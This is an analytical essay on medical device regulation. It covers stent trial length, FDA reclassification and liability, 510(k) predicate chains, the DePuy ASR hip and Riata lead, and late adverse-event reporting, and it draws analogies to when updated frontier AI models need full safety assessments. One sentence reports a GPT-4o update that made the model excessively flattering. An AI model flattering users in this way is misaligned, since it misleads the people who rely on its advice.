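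Some of the stents on sale in Europe were also in American trials, and European doctors could follow the results at conferences and in journals. Use of those stents became steadier, as expected if the trials helped doctors work out how good they were. Over two years, Grennan and Town's measure of volatility fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for stents in American trials, but only from 0.99 to 0.84 for the others. Doctors also used the stents in trials more as time went on, which makes sense if they avoid products they are unsure about.

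More information sometimes hurt the maker. Johnson & Johnson bought a stent called CoStar that had done well in small samples. The full American trial then showed that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, and its European market share fell sharply.

Grennan and Town considered whether companies with American operations were simply better at marketing. They repeated the analysis for the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which faced similar requirements in both regions, and found no sign of learning there. Still, the raw comparison for stents is fairly weak evidence of learning. Volatility fell by 0.34 more for stents in American trials than for the others, but the standard error was 0.25, and use of the other stents also rose a little. The case for learning therefore depends partly on the statistical model they then fitted.

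They found no evidence that doctors learned anything from using stents in ordinary practice. The likely reason is that nobody in Europe was systematically recording which stent each patient received and how the patient did afterwards.

### How long should a trial be?

In the model, each stent has a true average quality that nobody knows when it goes on sale. Doctors form an estimate, subtract a penalty for uncertainty and another for price, and choose the stent that comes out best for the patient. Trial results make the estimate more precise. If σ² is the variance of the estimate and T is the number of months of American-style trials beyond what Europe required, their results imply roughly:

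1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6T

The 10.4 reflects what doctors know about stents in general, the 18.8 reflects what they learn from European testing, and each month of American trials adds 1.6. European testing gave doctors as much information as almost 12 months of American trials. Every month of trials adds the same amount of information, but the benefit shrinks as less uncertainty remains. With European testing alone, the stent a doctor chose was worth on average $560 less than the doctor had expected. Adding 12 months of American trials would reduce that shortfall to $348, and adding 24 months would reduce it to $252.

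But each month of trials delays patients' access to the stent by a month and costs its maker about $1.6 million. Some makers would give up. Predicting exactly which ones was too complicated, so Grennan and Town worked out one case in which the cost deters nobody and another in which it probably deters too many. Total surplus, meaning the benefit to patients and hospitals plus the makers' profits, after trial costs, was largest when trials ran 16 or 17 months longer than Europe requires. It was then 4 to 6 per cent higher than under European rules.

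They concluded that US policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. That conclusion is slightly generous. Drug-coated stents reached the US 17 months after Europe, which matches the estimate, but the average delay for all stents was 10 months. With standard errors of two to four months, a 10-month delay is compatible with the best policy only if trial costs deter many makers.

Europe could have gained from more testing, but less than these figures suggest, because its doctors could already use the results of American testing. Once Grennan and Town allowed for this, the gain in total surplus fell to between 1.0 and 2.7 per cent, and the lower figure was not distinguishable from zero. If the US had cut its requirements to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4 per cent of its surplus.

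Better surveillance after release could do more good than requiring either more or less evidence before it. If doctors learned as much from a month of ordinary use as from a month of trials, at no extra cost, makers could start selling after European-style testing, and total surplus would be 15 to 18 per cent higher than with trials alone. Grennan and Town put the upper figure at $576 million a year for the US. But real surveillance costs money and lacks randomisation, and the learning rate they measured in Europe was zero. American regulators have come to rely more on registries, which track patients who have a given device. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on such registries, reports that clinical outcome data exist for only a small minority of devices.

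Even this best case includes the European trials. The model predicts that with no testing at all, about half as many patients would receive a stent, because doctors would not trust the products.

### When the FDA asked for less

The strongest evidence for lighter regulation comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), by the economist Parker Rogers. The paper studies 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and 56 low-risk types moved from class II to class I, such as ventilator tubing. Makers of the first group could then use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval, while makers of the second generally no longer needed clearance.

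Rogers compared the change in each reclassified type with the change over the same years in types that the FDA had not reclassified. The three comparison groups were types with similar earlier records, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified only later. Before the FDA acted, the reclassified types and the comparison types had followed similar trends, which makes it more plausible that the FDA's decisions caused the later differences.

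After the move from class III to class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA more than doubled. The number of firms submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600 per cent, from a base of only about 0.1 a year per device type. The least experienced firms increased their submissions most. Serious adverse events did not change significantly, but this is weak reassurance because there were only 12 device types and Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations.

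The move from class II to class I had smaller effects on innovation. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 per cent. Total patents rose by 62 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent. But that estimate covers only 15 device types, and it shrank by more than half when Rogers used professional medical coders instead of a language model to match devices with procedures.

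These devices also seem to have become safer. Hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to the comparison groups. Deaths may have fallen by 40 to 70 per cent, although each type of device had averaged only 0.2 deaths a year before.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for approval

Rogers argues that safety improved because makers became easier to sue. In the 1990s, makers that had met the FDA's requirements could often use this as a defence in court. They lost that defence when the FDA moved their devices to class I, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Small companies have less to fear from lawsuits because they can go bankrupt instead of paying. Consistent with this explanation, large companies improved safety more than small ones. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

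Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post on an earlier version of the study, attributes more of the safety gain to innovation itself. A maker that has to show substantial equivalence may avoid new technology, even if it is safer, so removing the requirement lets the maker build a better device. If innovation were the main reason for the gain, safety should probably have improved after 2015 as well.

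Makers who feared lawsuits might also have become more reluctant to report injuries. Against this, Rogers points to strict enforcement of the reporting rules and to the 2015 result. The 2015 result does not settle the matter, because the threat of lawsuits did not change that year. Patents mentioning safety became about twice as likely after the earlier deregulation, which is better evidence against under-reporting. The improvement in safety is probably real, but its size is less certain than the percentages suggest.

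A maker's legal protection depends on how closely the FDA has examined its device. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's heart artery. His doctor had used it on a kind of blockage that the label warned against, and inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, claiming that Medtronic had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against them. The 1976 device law forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the court held that a state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products count as requirements. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, so New York could not hold Medtronic to a different standard.

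The court had already decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance does not give this protection, because the FDA checks such a device for equivalence, not safety. Patients can therefore generally claim less when the FDA has demanded more evidence before sale. The two routes differ in legal exposure as well as in evidence, which is another reason to be careful with Dubin and colleagues' finding that makers recall PMA devices more often.

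The 8–1 ruling still lets patients sue when a maker has broken FDA rules, though lower courts disagree about which claims qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* describes the wider dispute. Supporters of the ruling want one national standard and trust the FDA's scientists more than juries to weigh risks against benefits. Opponents answer that a maker who discovers a danger after approval now has less reason to act on it, and that lawsuits can reveal facts that the maker kept from the FDA. The second objection is serious for a system that depends on makers to report their own problems.

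The dates are a problem for Rogers's explanation. The main group of class II devices moved to class I in 1998, two years after *Lohr*, so their makers should already have lost much of their protection. They kept some of it because, as Sreekumar and Horton explain in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, some courts still blocked claims where the FDA had set special controls for a type of device. But if only partial protection remained, it is harder to believe that losing it cut hospitalisations by more than 60 per cent.

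Current law also limits what regulators can expect from further deregulation. Many makers of class II devices now have little protection from lawsuits to lose, so moving their products to class I may help innovation without making anyone safer. Moving a device from class III to class II would now expose its maker to many more lawsuits, but Rogers's 12 cases cannot show how makers would respond, because according to Rogers the makers in those cases kept their legal defence.

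### Stents and ventilator tubing

These results conflict less than they seem to. Grennan and Town studied new versions of an implant that can kill if it fails, while Rogers studied established device types that the FDA had already judged safe enough for lighter rules. Rogers also found that after reclassification, serious events tended to become a larger share of all adverse event reports for newer device types and a smaller share for older ones. For moves from class III to class II, the dividing line was about 30 years after a type first appeared. For moves from class II to class I, it was about 63 years.

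These ages are rough estimates. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the relationship with age was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level for either move. The ages still narrow the case for deregulation. In a summary of a 2023 draft, Rogers had suggested that the benefits might extend across 2,500 class II device types, but only a quarter of class II types are more than 63 years old.

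Grennan and Town's model also supports lighter rules for familiar products. They changed one assumption at a time and recalculated the best trial length. The ranges below run from the case where trial costs deter many makers to the case where they deter none.

| Assumption | Best extra trial length (months) | Gain in total surplus over European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 16–17 | 3.9–6.3% |
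| Quality of new stents half as uncertain | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Quality of new stents twice as uncertain | 18–19 | 10.2–13.1% |
| Trials one-fifth as informative | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as informative | 9–11 | 12.6–14.5% |
| Trials five times as expensive | 0–17 | 0.0–6.3% |
| No older stents on the market | 7–8 | 3.7–5.4% |

If doctors already know roughly how well a new product will work, or would learn little from the trial, extra testing has little value. The estimate of the best trial length for stents is therefore a poor guide for other products. It is probably too long even for stents, because in the model, trial length doesn't affect how much firms invent. Rogers's results suggest that firms invent more when approval is cheaper, so a regulator would have to count the inventions that long trials discourage.

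The model cannot show what would happen if a regulator dropped basic safety testing, because both the US and the EU required it. It also assumes well-informed buyers. Heart specialists follow trial results closely and can switch stents if one performs poorly, but most users of a consumer product cannot be expected to do the same.

Stents were also improving slowly. Between 2004 and 2013, the range available in Europe grew, but the average quality of new ones stayed about the same, so a patient who had to wait for the latest stent usually lost little. Users would lose far more by waiting 16 months for a frontier AI model, because its developer would probably have replaced it several times by then.

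## What happens when a product is changed many times after its first approval?

When a maker changes a device that is already on sale, the maker and the FDA usually carry over the evidence for the earlier version and look at what is different. This saves repeated work and is usually sound for one small change. But the earlier version may itself have been changed from the one before it, so small declines in performance can add up. Suppose each new version fails 5 per cent more often than the last, a difference too small for the tests to detect. Every version could be approved, yet after 15 of them the failure rate would have roughly doubled.

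A device can change gradually on either of the main routes to market, through its chain of predicates if it is a 510(k) device or through supplements if it has premarket approval.

### Chains of predicates

Some of these chains rest on very little public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later ones.

Two of the 11 dated from before the 1976 law. The FDA's database had no summary of the evidence for six others, although the law requires one. The summaries for the last three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and presented no clinical data. The makers may have shown the FDA more evidence than the public can see, but a surgeon choosing a mesh could not check whether they had.

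A recalled device can also serve as a predicate. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that a recalled device is ruled out only if the FDA required its removal or a court found it misbranded. Makers start almost all recalls themselves, so few recalls rule a device out. It makes some sense for a maker that has repaired a faulty pump to compare the new pump with the old one, but the new pump may inherit the fault or the design habits that led to it.

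In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues measured how often recalled devices had predicates that were also recalled. They studied the 156 510(k) devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021, and could identify predicates for 127 of them. Of those 127, 56 (44.1 per cent) had a predicate with a class I recall. Makers had also used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 later ones. For 50 of those 104, at least one of the later devices had a class I recall.

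Those shares could be high because some kinds of device are recalled more often, so Kadakia and colleagues also compared descendants of recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants had 6.4 times the risk of a later class I recall (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4), but such recalls are rare. If the controls had the 0.8 per cent rate that the earlier comparison of the two routes found for 510(k) devices, about 5 per cent of the descendants would have a class I recall. Matching also removes only the differences that the researchers matched on. A recalled predicate is probably a useful warning sign, but we cannot tell from the study how often the fault passed from one device to the next.

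Everhart and colleagues used a much larger sample in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, and counted class II recalls as well as class I. About 6 per cent of their devices cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8 per cent that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. That is a big increase on the average recall rate of 11.4 per cent, though the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

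They also found that the chance of recall was related to the number and age of a device's predicates. The average device cited 2.6 predicates, and an increase of one standard deviation in that number went with a rise of 1.25 percentage points in the chance of recall. An increase of one standard deviation in the age of the newest predicate went with a fall of 0.78 points. Both effects are small, but the second is surprising because critics of the 510(k) route often worry about chains that go back to untested devices from before 1976. Here, devices with newer predicates were slightly more likely to be recalled.

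University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* offers the explanation that people understand the safety of newer predicates less well. When a device has been on sale for only a few months, its faults have had little time to appear, so a new device's similarity to it is weak evidence of safety. The researchers suspect that citing several predicates raises the risk because parts that work separately can interact badly. They want makers to disclose any recall of a predicate and explain why the new device does not share the problem, which makers do not currently have to do. They would keep the 510(k) route, which they think encourages innovation and competition.

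### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold its ASR hip in two forms. The resurfacing version capped the patient's own thigh bone, while the ASR XL replaced the whole joint. In both, a metal head moved against a metal cup. Metal was supposed to outlast the plastic lining of a conventional hip, which wears away, so that younger, more active patients may need another operation.

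*Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), a BMJ investigation, reports that both forms went on sale in Europe in 2003 after simulator tests that met European standards. European rules did not require a trial in patients. In the United States the two forms took different routes, which allows a rough comparison.

Resurfacing was a new technique in the United States, so DePuy had to seek premarket approval and run a clinical trial. A two-year follow-up found fractures in 4.9 per cent of the ASR patients. Surgeons experienced in resurfacing should have had no more than about 1 per cent a year, and the FDA asked why an experienced investigator was seeing so many. DePuy withdrew its application, and the FDA never approved the resurfacing version, though some American surgeons used it anyway.

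The XL needed only 510(k) clearance, which it received in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces it back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. A maker can claim equivalence to pieces of earlier devices, so a new hip implant may combine parts that no surgeon has implanted together. Surgeons had stopped using some of the earlier devices in such chains because those devices performed badly.

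The trial of the resurfacing version mainly exposed fractures in the neck of the thigh bone. Surgeons remove the neck when fitting a total hip replacement like the XL, so the result does not show that a trial would have kept the XL off the American market too. Wear ruined many ASR hips. David Langton, a researcher in north-east England, argued that the cup was too shallow, so its edge rubbed against the head. The metal debris destroyed the tissue around the joint. According to Langton, problems first emerged in some patients about two years after surgery. A trial of the XL would have needed to follow patients for longer than that to have a good chance of showing the damage.

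National joint registries did show the problem, because they record hip operations and any later revision (surgery to replace a failed implant) and can calculate a failure rate from them. Graves, who directed the Australian registry, writes in *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011) that it first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006. In 2007 it classed that version as an outlier, with more than twice the revision rate of other resurfacing implants and about 5 per cent revised within two years. It classed both versions as outliers in 2008 and 2009. So a closely related product already had a bad record in Australia when the FDA cleared the XL in July 2008.

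DePuy blamed the way surgeons positioned the implant. The registry's data were evidence against this, because surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009. It recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that surgeons had revised 12 per cent of the resurfacing implants and 13 per cent of the XLs within five years. The XL figure was more than four times the average for all hip replacements. DePuy told the BMJ that it had acted at the appropriate time, given what it knew.

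By then about 93,000 people had an ASR hip. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) gives a revision rate of 44 per cent at ten years, compared with British guidance of less than 5 per cent. Revision is a second major operation, and it fails more often than the first.

### Strings of supplements

A device with premarket approval has at least had a clinical trial at the start. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) covers 10,776 supplements for 373 devices approved from 2008 to 2019. The table shows what each type of supplement is for and how common it was in that sample.

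| Type of supplement | Typical use | Share of supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New medical uses, some major design changes | 1.2% |
| 180-day | Major design or labelling changes | 16.7% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 11.5% |
| Special | Labelling changes that improve safety | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 67.3% |

Only panel-track supplements must include clinical data, though makers occasionally provide it for other types. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, found new clinical data in 15 of the 64 supplements of the 180-day type that the FDA approved for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar devices from 2010 to 2012. From 1979 to 2012, the agency approved 77 original applications for these heart devices and 5,829 supplements. The typical approval stayed active for 15 years. More than a third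 of the supplements changed the design, so the device a patient received could be very different from the one in the original trial.

Dubin and colleagues studied 373 devices to see whether those with more supplements had more recalls. The devices had a median of 2.5 supplements a year, and makers had recalled 97 of them by the end of 2021. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 44 per cent) and a 32 per cent higher risk of a class I recall (6 to 64 per cent). These estimates adjust for whether the device was for the heart and how many panel-track supplements it had.

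The link appears in their data, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that wide use of a device could lead to both more supplements and more recalls. A maker that discovers a fault may also file a supplement to fix it, in which case the fault caused the supplement. Two-thirds of the supplements were for manufacturing changes, so the result is not mainly about designs drifting from the original. The researchers also used the square root of the cumulative number of supplements to make the model fit, which is another reason not to take "28 per cent per supplement" too literally.

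After accounting for the total number of supplements, the study found that the number of panel-track supplements did not predict recalls. It suggests that the clinical data may have offered some protection, since these are the riskier changes. That is plausible, but there were only 132 such supplements, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

The FDA's records make it hard to connect a recall to an earlier design change. In 2010 the agency approved a supplement that changed the design of the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II, which is a pump that helps a failing heart. In 2012 the pump had a class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. The recall entry does not mention the supplement, and Dubin and colleagues could connect the two only because other researchers had studied the case, which nobody has done for most recalls.

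### The Riata defibrillator lead

A defibrillator lead is an insulated wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, so the device can monitor the heartbeat and deliver a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. St. Jude Medical's Riata lead reached the market through a real-time supplement, the type meant for minor design changes. Medtech Insight's *Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications* cites a count of 78 supplements from the original approval in 1996 to 2012.

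In some Riata leads, the wires inside wore through the silicone insulation and came out. A *New England Journal of Medicine* blog (2012) reports that doctors first saw this on moving X-rays in 2008. St. Jude stopped selling the leads in late 2010, and its letter to doctors of 28 November 2011 became a Class I recall. By then it had sold more than 227,000 leads.

Complaints can greatly understate how common a fault is. St. Jude Medical's letter, *Important Product Information Update* (2011), put the rate of exposed wires at 0.10 per cent, based on complaints and returned leads. When doctors in Belfast X-rayed their own patients, they found exposed wires in 25 out of 165, or 15 per cent. Twenty of those 25 leads had no electrical abnormality, so neither doctor nor patient would have had a reason to complain.

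St. Jude pointed out that Belfast had used an unusually large share of the models most prone to the fault, but this explains only a little of the gap. The complaint rate for those models was 0.64 per cent, so even if every Belfast patient had had one, that rate would have predicted about one case, not 25. A hospital in Frankfurt found exposed wires in 2 per cent of its leads, much lower than in Belfast but 20 times the company's figure. By July 2013, St. Jude Medical's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2013) put the rate found by screening at about 25 per cent for the original Riata and 10 per cent for a thinner version, the Riata ST.

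A clinical trial before approval would probably not have found the Riata fault, since most follow patients for less than a year. *Riata ICD lead defects* describes the screening of 245 patients. Doctors found exposed wires in none of the leads implanted for less than three years, 13 per cent of those implanted for three to five years, and 26 per cent of those implanted for longer. Since 2008 the FDA has required makers of new or substantially modified defibrillator leads to follow at least 1,000 patients for five years after approval. Such a study might well have found the fault if doctors had X-rayed the patients.

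A lead with exposed wires has not necessarily failed. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites a study of 4,358 Riata leads in which 5.2 per cent of the original version and 3.3 per cent of the ST version had failed electrically after a median of five years. The article describes such rates as in line with those of earlier defibrillator leads. The FDA was still worried that leads with visible damage would be more likely to fail later.

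Doctors could do little for people who already had the lead, and about 79,000 leads were still in American patients in 2011. FDA's *Premature Insulation Failure in Recalled Riata Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD) Leads* advised doctors to X-ray patients and monitor their leads, remotely if possible. It advised against routine removal, because taking out an old lead can injure or kill the patient. St. Jude had reports of two deaths associated with removing leads that had exposed wires. If a lead had both damaged insulation and an electrical fault, doctors were to consider replacing it, and could leave the old one in place with its end capped.

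Supplements probably also helped solve the problem. The thinner Riata ST had a lower rate of exposed wires than the original. St. Jude later changed the insulation material, and by November 2011 it had sold 278,000 leads with the new material and received no reports of exposed wires in them. Reports had badly understated the fault in the older leads, so the FDA sensibly ordered a study of the new ones as well. But if St. Jude had needed a full trial for every change, patients would have waited longer for the better insulation.

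Researchers have therefore proposed keeping supplements but limiting how much a device can change through them. Healio's *Many cardiac implantable device models approved without new clinical data* (2014) reports that Rome and colleagues suggested having an expert panel review each active approval every five to seven years to decide whether the old clinical data still apply. Hope Caughron and Sanket Dhruva would cap the number of supplements a device can have without new clinical safety data. Either rule would catch a build-up of small changes that each look harmless.

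### When does an updated AI model need a full assessment?

Like device makers, AI developers must decide whether each update needs a full assessment, because assessments take time and many updates are small. The FDA lets makers of some devices agree with it in advance on permitted changes, in a predetermined change control plan. Frontier AI developers have mostly written their own rules, in safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them.

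Several of these rules have used effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

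OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Its April 2025 revision relied more on judgement, and covered incremental updates if their abilities had increased unexpectedly. All three companies have revised their frameworks since setting these numerical triggers, so the numbers show how such rules can work but may no longer apply.

The choice of baseline matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose a developer releases a series of updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, and must run a full assessment after a fourfold increase. If it compares each update only with the one before, it never has to run an assessment, whereas comparing with the last fully assessed model triggers one at the fourth update, when compute has grown about fivefold. Anthropic's 2024 rule used the last fully assessed model as its baseline,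 and its six-month limit resembles the periodic review that Rome and colleagues proposed for heart devices. A rule that depends on an unexpected jump is weaker here, since a long series of expected small gains might never trigger it.

These frameworks also differ from 510(k) clearance by setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A model can cross such a threshold even if it is only slightly better than its predecessor. Developers compare a new model with an earlier one mainly to decide how much testing to do. The predicate problem can still arise at that stage if a developer wrongly concludes that the old results apply to the new model.

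Measuring only ability is one way to make that mistake. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without making it much more capable, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A developer can also connect an unchanged model to new tools, such as a web browser or a user's email. Tests of the model alone are then weak evidence of how the combination will behave, just as separate records for a cup and a head are weak evidence of how a new hip implant that combines them will perform.

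The strongest objection to the comparison is that an AI developer can test each version again. A maker of hip implants cannot do this in any useful time, because wear takes years to appear in patients. An AI developer can run thousands of automated tests on a new model within days and run the same tests on every earlier version it has kept, so it does not have to assume that the new model is like the old one. For anything that automated tests can measure, the main reason to rely on an earlier model's results is cost, and that is a poor reason when millions of people may soon be using the new model.

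But parts of a full assessment are slow. Experts need time to look for ways around the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task require human participants. If new versions come out every few weeks, a developer will be tempted to repeat only the automated tests and reuse earlier results for the rest. Some effects, such as users coming to depend on a model's advice, may take months of use to appear, and retesting before release won't make them appear sooner.

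Repeating a test also doesn't improve it. The ASR hip met the European standards for simulator tests, but DePuy could have repeated those tests for every version without learning how the hip would perform in a patient. An AI developer that retests every model in full no longer relies on outdated evidence, but it still needs tests that can detect the harms that matter.

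## How long does it take from the first sign of harm to a completed recall?

When tests before release miss a fault, the damage depends on how long the product stays in use afterwards. With a medical device, someone first has to notice a problem and tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer reports it to the FDA, and somebody at the company or the agency has to recognise a pattern. Then the manufacturer starts a recall and repairs or collects the devices. Researchers have mostly timed these steps separately, so there is no good average for the whole sequence. For the most serious recalls, the recall itself takes about a year and a half. For Philips's breathing machines, the steps before the recall took eleven years.

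### Noticing a problem and passing it on

Many problems are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45 per cent had come across an adverse event involving a device, while 17 per cent had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of surveys, and the results varied widely, but they suggest that fewer than half of the professionals who see such an event ever report one. Patients may not suspect the device. A sore throat on waking has many more likely causes than a breathing machine, and most people with exposed wires in their Riata heart leads felt nothing.

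When a complaint does reach the manufacturer, its staff decide whether the problem is serious enough for the law to require a report. This takes judgement. Black dust in a filter, for example, could come from a failing part or from a dirty bedroom, and the company has a financial interest in concluding that it came from the bedroom.

FDA inspectors sometimes find problems that a manufacturer has not reported. GAO describes a warming blanket that burned patients' skin. An inspector discovered in 2023 that the manufacturer had reported none of these burns and had no proper procedure for deciding what to report. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall that December.

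### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked how often manufacturers met the usual 30-day deadline. For every first report that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

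Of the 4.4 million reports, 71 per cent arrived on time, 4.5 per cent took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 per cent took longer. The other 15.5 per cent had missing or impossible dates. The table uses the counts in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* and treats a report as late only if its dates show that it was.

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
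|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injuries | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunctions | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

Manufacturers reported deaths more quickly than malfunctions. Two-thirds of all late reports took more than six months. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports is too high because it includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which must have been on time.

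The 13.5 per cent could also be too low, because changed dates can make late reports look punctual. When a manufacturer sends more information about an event it has already reported, the FDA tells it to replace the date it first learned of the event with a newer one. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* examined more than 100,000 reports from two dozen large manufacturers and found changed dates on one in five. The FDA keeps the earlier versions, but the public database does not show them. If the new date falls after the day the FDA received the original report, the manufacturer appears to have reported the event before learning of it, which may explain some of the impossible dates.

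Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson sent 25.2 per cent of them, Medtronic 19.5 per cent and Dentsply 10.1 per cent (Schneider, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, 2025). Becton Dickinson explained that after an FDA inspection in March 2020 it reviewed 2 million service records and reported the events it found there (AHCJ, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025). The FDA still got the information late, but if that explanation is right, the company's share partly reflects a belated effort to find unreported events, and a company that never searched its old records would show fewer late reports.

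Late reports also tend to arrive together. One glucose monitor accounted for 7 per cent of them, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer had been sending other reports about the monitor on time, but it sent all the late ones in the month it issued a recall, when they were no longer useful as a warning.

Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those about class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for class I, the lowest-risk class. This may be because a failed implant takes longer to investigate than a torn bandage, and the deadline is the same for both. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays had harmed anyone.

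### Why reports do not give a rate of harm

Even punctual reports cannot show how dangerous a device is. To estimate the share of users that a device harms, one would need something like this:

rate of harm = (R × c) / (s × N)

MAUDE supplies the number of reports (R), but not the share of reported events that the device caused (c), the share of real harms that are reported (s), or the number of users (N).

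Suppose there are 100 reports of harm involving an infusion pump. If the pump caused half of the reported harms, people report one harm in ten, and 50,000 patients use the pump, then it harms 1 per cent of them. If it caused a tenth of the reported harms, people report half of all harms, and 500,000 patients use it, then it harms 0.004 per cent. The same 100 reports fit both cases, although the pump is 250 times as dangerous in the first.

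The FDA warns about all three unknowns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, and adds that reports can be inaccurate. Finding the cause usually requires examining the device, but manufacturers had done so in only 37 per cent of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. The share of harms that people report can also change quickly when a device is in the news, so reports can rise without a rise in harm.

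Reports are more useful as a reason to investigate. In 2022 FDA staff noticed a pattern in reports about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and wrote to health care providers about it. Two days later the manufacturer sent its customers new advice. The advice was not enough, and in July 2024, after 77 complaints in four years about problems ranging from poor ventilation to death, the company told customers to stop using the tubes.

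The FDA also needs enough staff to read the reports. ProPublica found that around 2010 about 20 people at the agency read them, using software so poor that they wrote the worst cases on Post-it notes. The FDA did not say how many people read them now. By 2022 the number of reports was nearly 30 times the number in 2005. More staff could help when the warnings are already in the database, but might not have helped with the glucose monitor, whose late reports arrived with the recall.

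### The studies that the FDA orders

A study with a known number of patients can give a rate. *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022* (Mooghali et al., 2024) reviews the available evidence, from before and after sale, for the 157 recalled heart devices mentioned earlier.

They found clinical testing before sale for only 30 of the 157 devices (19.1 per cent). Such testing was common for devices with an original premarket approval, or PMA (17 of 20), less common for those with a PMA supplement (6 of 25), and rare for 510(k) devices (7 of 112). The tests were often weak. MedTech Dive reports that 18 of the studies had no control group, and that about four-fifths used a substitute measure for the benefit patients care about.

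The FDA had required post-approval studies for 22 of the 45 PMA devices, and 14 of those 22 had reported delays. None of the 112 devices cleared through 510(k) was under FDA-ordered surveillance, although the agency can order it for many of them. So for most of these devices, the only systematic source of safety information was the kind of report that MAUDE collects. The FDA had justified asking for less evidence before approval by promising more afterwards, so the delays are a serious problem for its policy.

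The study includes only recalled devices, and the FDA's summaries may leave out some tests, so it cannot show that untested devices are more likely to be recalled. The median recall covered 7,649 units, so a problem discovered late can affect many people. Of the devices studied, 42 had more than one class I recall. See and colleagues suggest that the FDA set standard follow-up schedules based on a device's risk, as the European Union has recently done.

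### From the start of a recall to its end

The FDA ordered none of the 3,934 recalls that GAO counted for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Before ordering one, it must tell the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and warn its users, then offer a hearing. FDA officials told GAO that this takes a lot of time and staff, so they negotiate instead.

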